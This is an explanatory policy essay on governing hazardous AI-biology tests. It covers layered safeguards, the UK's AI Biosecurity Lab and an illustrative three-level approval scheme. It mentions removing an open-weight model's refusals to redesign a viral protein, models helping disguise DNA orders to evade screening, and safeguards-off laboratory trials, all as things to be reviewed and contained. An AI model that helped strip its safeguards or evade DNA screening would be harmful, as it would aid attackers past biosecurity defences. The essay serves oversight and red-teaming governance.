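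Layers of safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each stop 80% of attackers. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% of attackers get past all three. If everyone who gets past the first layer also gets past the second, 4% get past all three, five times as many. An AI model that answers dangerous questions and also helps disguise a DNA order could help the same attacker past two layers.

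Safety tests can reveal such links before an attacker finds them. SecureBio's screening-evasion task does this for DNA orders. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a separate paper in RAND's catalogue, lists safety bug bounties among the measures for a layered defence.

The layers also reduce what any one approval system has to achieve. If a committee overlooks a risky software test, a DNA supplier may still refuse the order. But restrictions on data, accounts and materials all burden ordinary scientists as well as attackers, and the burdens add up. Guerra accepts that most of biology should remain open, and told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

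### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in late October 2026, is part of a £165 million national initiative. The lab gets £100 million, and the other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The AI companies are contributing mostly credits for their own models. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reproduce the government's announcement, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab can't use these credits to pay a virologist or to test a rival company's model. Both companies also offer "trusted" access to models, presumably on terms they will help to set.

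The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has yet to announce. The lab will first work to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times lists preventing AI-assisted weapons among the lab's aims, but the government's text doesn't mention evaluating commercial models for dangerous capabilities.

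It also contains no rules about who may test a model, what a tester must submit, or who decides what to publish. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that details of the lab's remit and operations had not yet emerged. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models and will get an extra £120 million.

The lab could still become a useful place for hazardous tests. It will have specialists in both AI and biology, access to advanced models, and some independence from the companies. If it wrote and published a procedure for approving tests, other institutions could copy it without waiting for a law.

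### An illustrative scheme with three levels

A procedure of this kind could be fairly simple. The illustrative scheme below sorts tests by what the tester is trying to get from the model and whether the work involves a laboratory. The costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Tests covered | Before starting | Cost to the researcher | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Ordinary benchmarks | Nothing | None | No one needs to |
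| Notice | Computer tests expected to yield hazardous outputs | Send a notice and a publication plan | A day or two of writing, plus secure storage | University, funder, or a developer that supplies special access |
| Review | Safeguards-off work linked to a laboratory | Get approval from independent reviewers | Weeks or months, and perhaps a changed design | The same bodies, plus the laboratory |

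At the open level, a retired engineer who spends $16 asking Claude Opus 5.5 about virology would need no permission. She could ask her questions again the following week, which would be worthwhile because the model's refusals changed a lot between October 29 and November 5. If she needed approval for each run, she would probably miss such changes.

One objection is that the tester decides for herself that her benchmark is ordinary. The format of a test isn't enough to classify it. BioTIER is a set of written questions, but SecureBio put 249 of the most dangerous ones to 52 models ten times each, for a total of 129,480 attempts to get a hazardous answer. Many of the models were permissive, so SecureBio should have expected hazardous text, and its test would belong at the notice level. A short public list of examples would help testers classify their own work, and most mistakes would do little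 harm because an attacker can ask a public model the same questions.

At the notice level, the computer scientist who removes an open-weight model's refusals and has it redesign a viral protein would send her university's IRE a notice describing the task, the storage, the stopping rule and what she intends to publish. She could then start the same day. The secure computer would be her main added burden, since she ought to write the plan anyway.

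A researcher's university could discipline her for skipping the notice, and a funder could make the notice a condition of her grant. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, already sets out safeguards it expects in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*. But nobody could enforce the notice against someone who runs the same model at home with her own money.

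The most serious problem is that a notice doesn't delay a test. A researcher who wanted to ask the model for a complete pandemic virus, with no plans to make it, could still begin at once. That is too lenient for the most dangerous computer tests. The IRE could have three working days to move a test up to the review level, though everyone else who sends a notice would then have a short wait.

**Review level.** The trial in which 153 novices tried to learn laboratory techniques belongs at this level, because the volunteers used models without safety classifiers in a real laboratory. The trial already had an advisory board that considered misuse. The scheme would make such a board compulsory and independent, so the funders' representatives could no longer sit on it.

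The AI developers could enforce the review by refusing to switch off their classifiers until they had seen the approval, and the laboratory could refuse to host the test. A company that used its own model, laboratory and money could ignore the review unless Congress passed a law requiring it.

This level arguably puts the heaviest burden on some of the most informative tests. A question benchmark can't show whether a beginner will succeed in a laboratory, and the novice trial used only harmless organisms. If the review took three months, the organisers might give up or test an outdated model. A fast route for harmless organisms and standing approval for a series of trials would both help, but reviewers would still need to consider what the volunteers might learn.

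### A test that becomes more dangerous

Suppose the computer scientist's test is already running at the notice level. Under her plan, a program scores the designs without anyone reading them and stops the run if a score goes above an agreed limit. The program stops the run at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and she sees the alert at nine.

The scheme could borrow the July 2026 policy's rule to halt and report within 24 hours, which doesn't cover her because she has worked only on a computer. She would leave the run stopped, lock away the model and the designs, and tell the IRE what had happened, where the files were and who had seen them. She wouldn't attach the designs to the report or ask a colleague whether they looked dangerous.

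The 24 hours should run from the alert at 2 a.m., which gives her until 2 a.m. on Wednesday. If the period started only when she read the alert, a tester could extend the deadline by not reading it.

The IRE would then have a virologist examine the designs on the secure computer. If the score was a mistake, the test could continue. If the designs looked plausible, the IRE could end the test, delete the files and let her publish a general finding. If someone wanted to make one of the designs to find out whether it worked, the project would move to the review level, and the July policy would also apply.

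Halting the work achieves less here than in a virology laboratory, because copies of the files may survive and anyone with the same open-weight model could repeat the run. The report would still be useful if the IRE confidentially warned the companies that screen DNA orders, who could then check whether their software would catch the design.

False alarms would be common at first, since nobody has much experience setting these limits. If the IRE had to answer within, say, three working days, each false alarm might delay testing by a few days. Without a deadline, testers would learn to set their limits so high that the alarm never went off.
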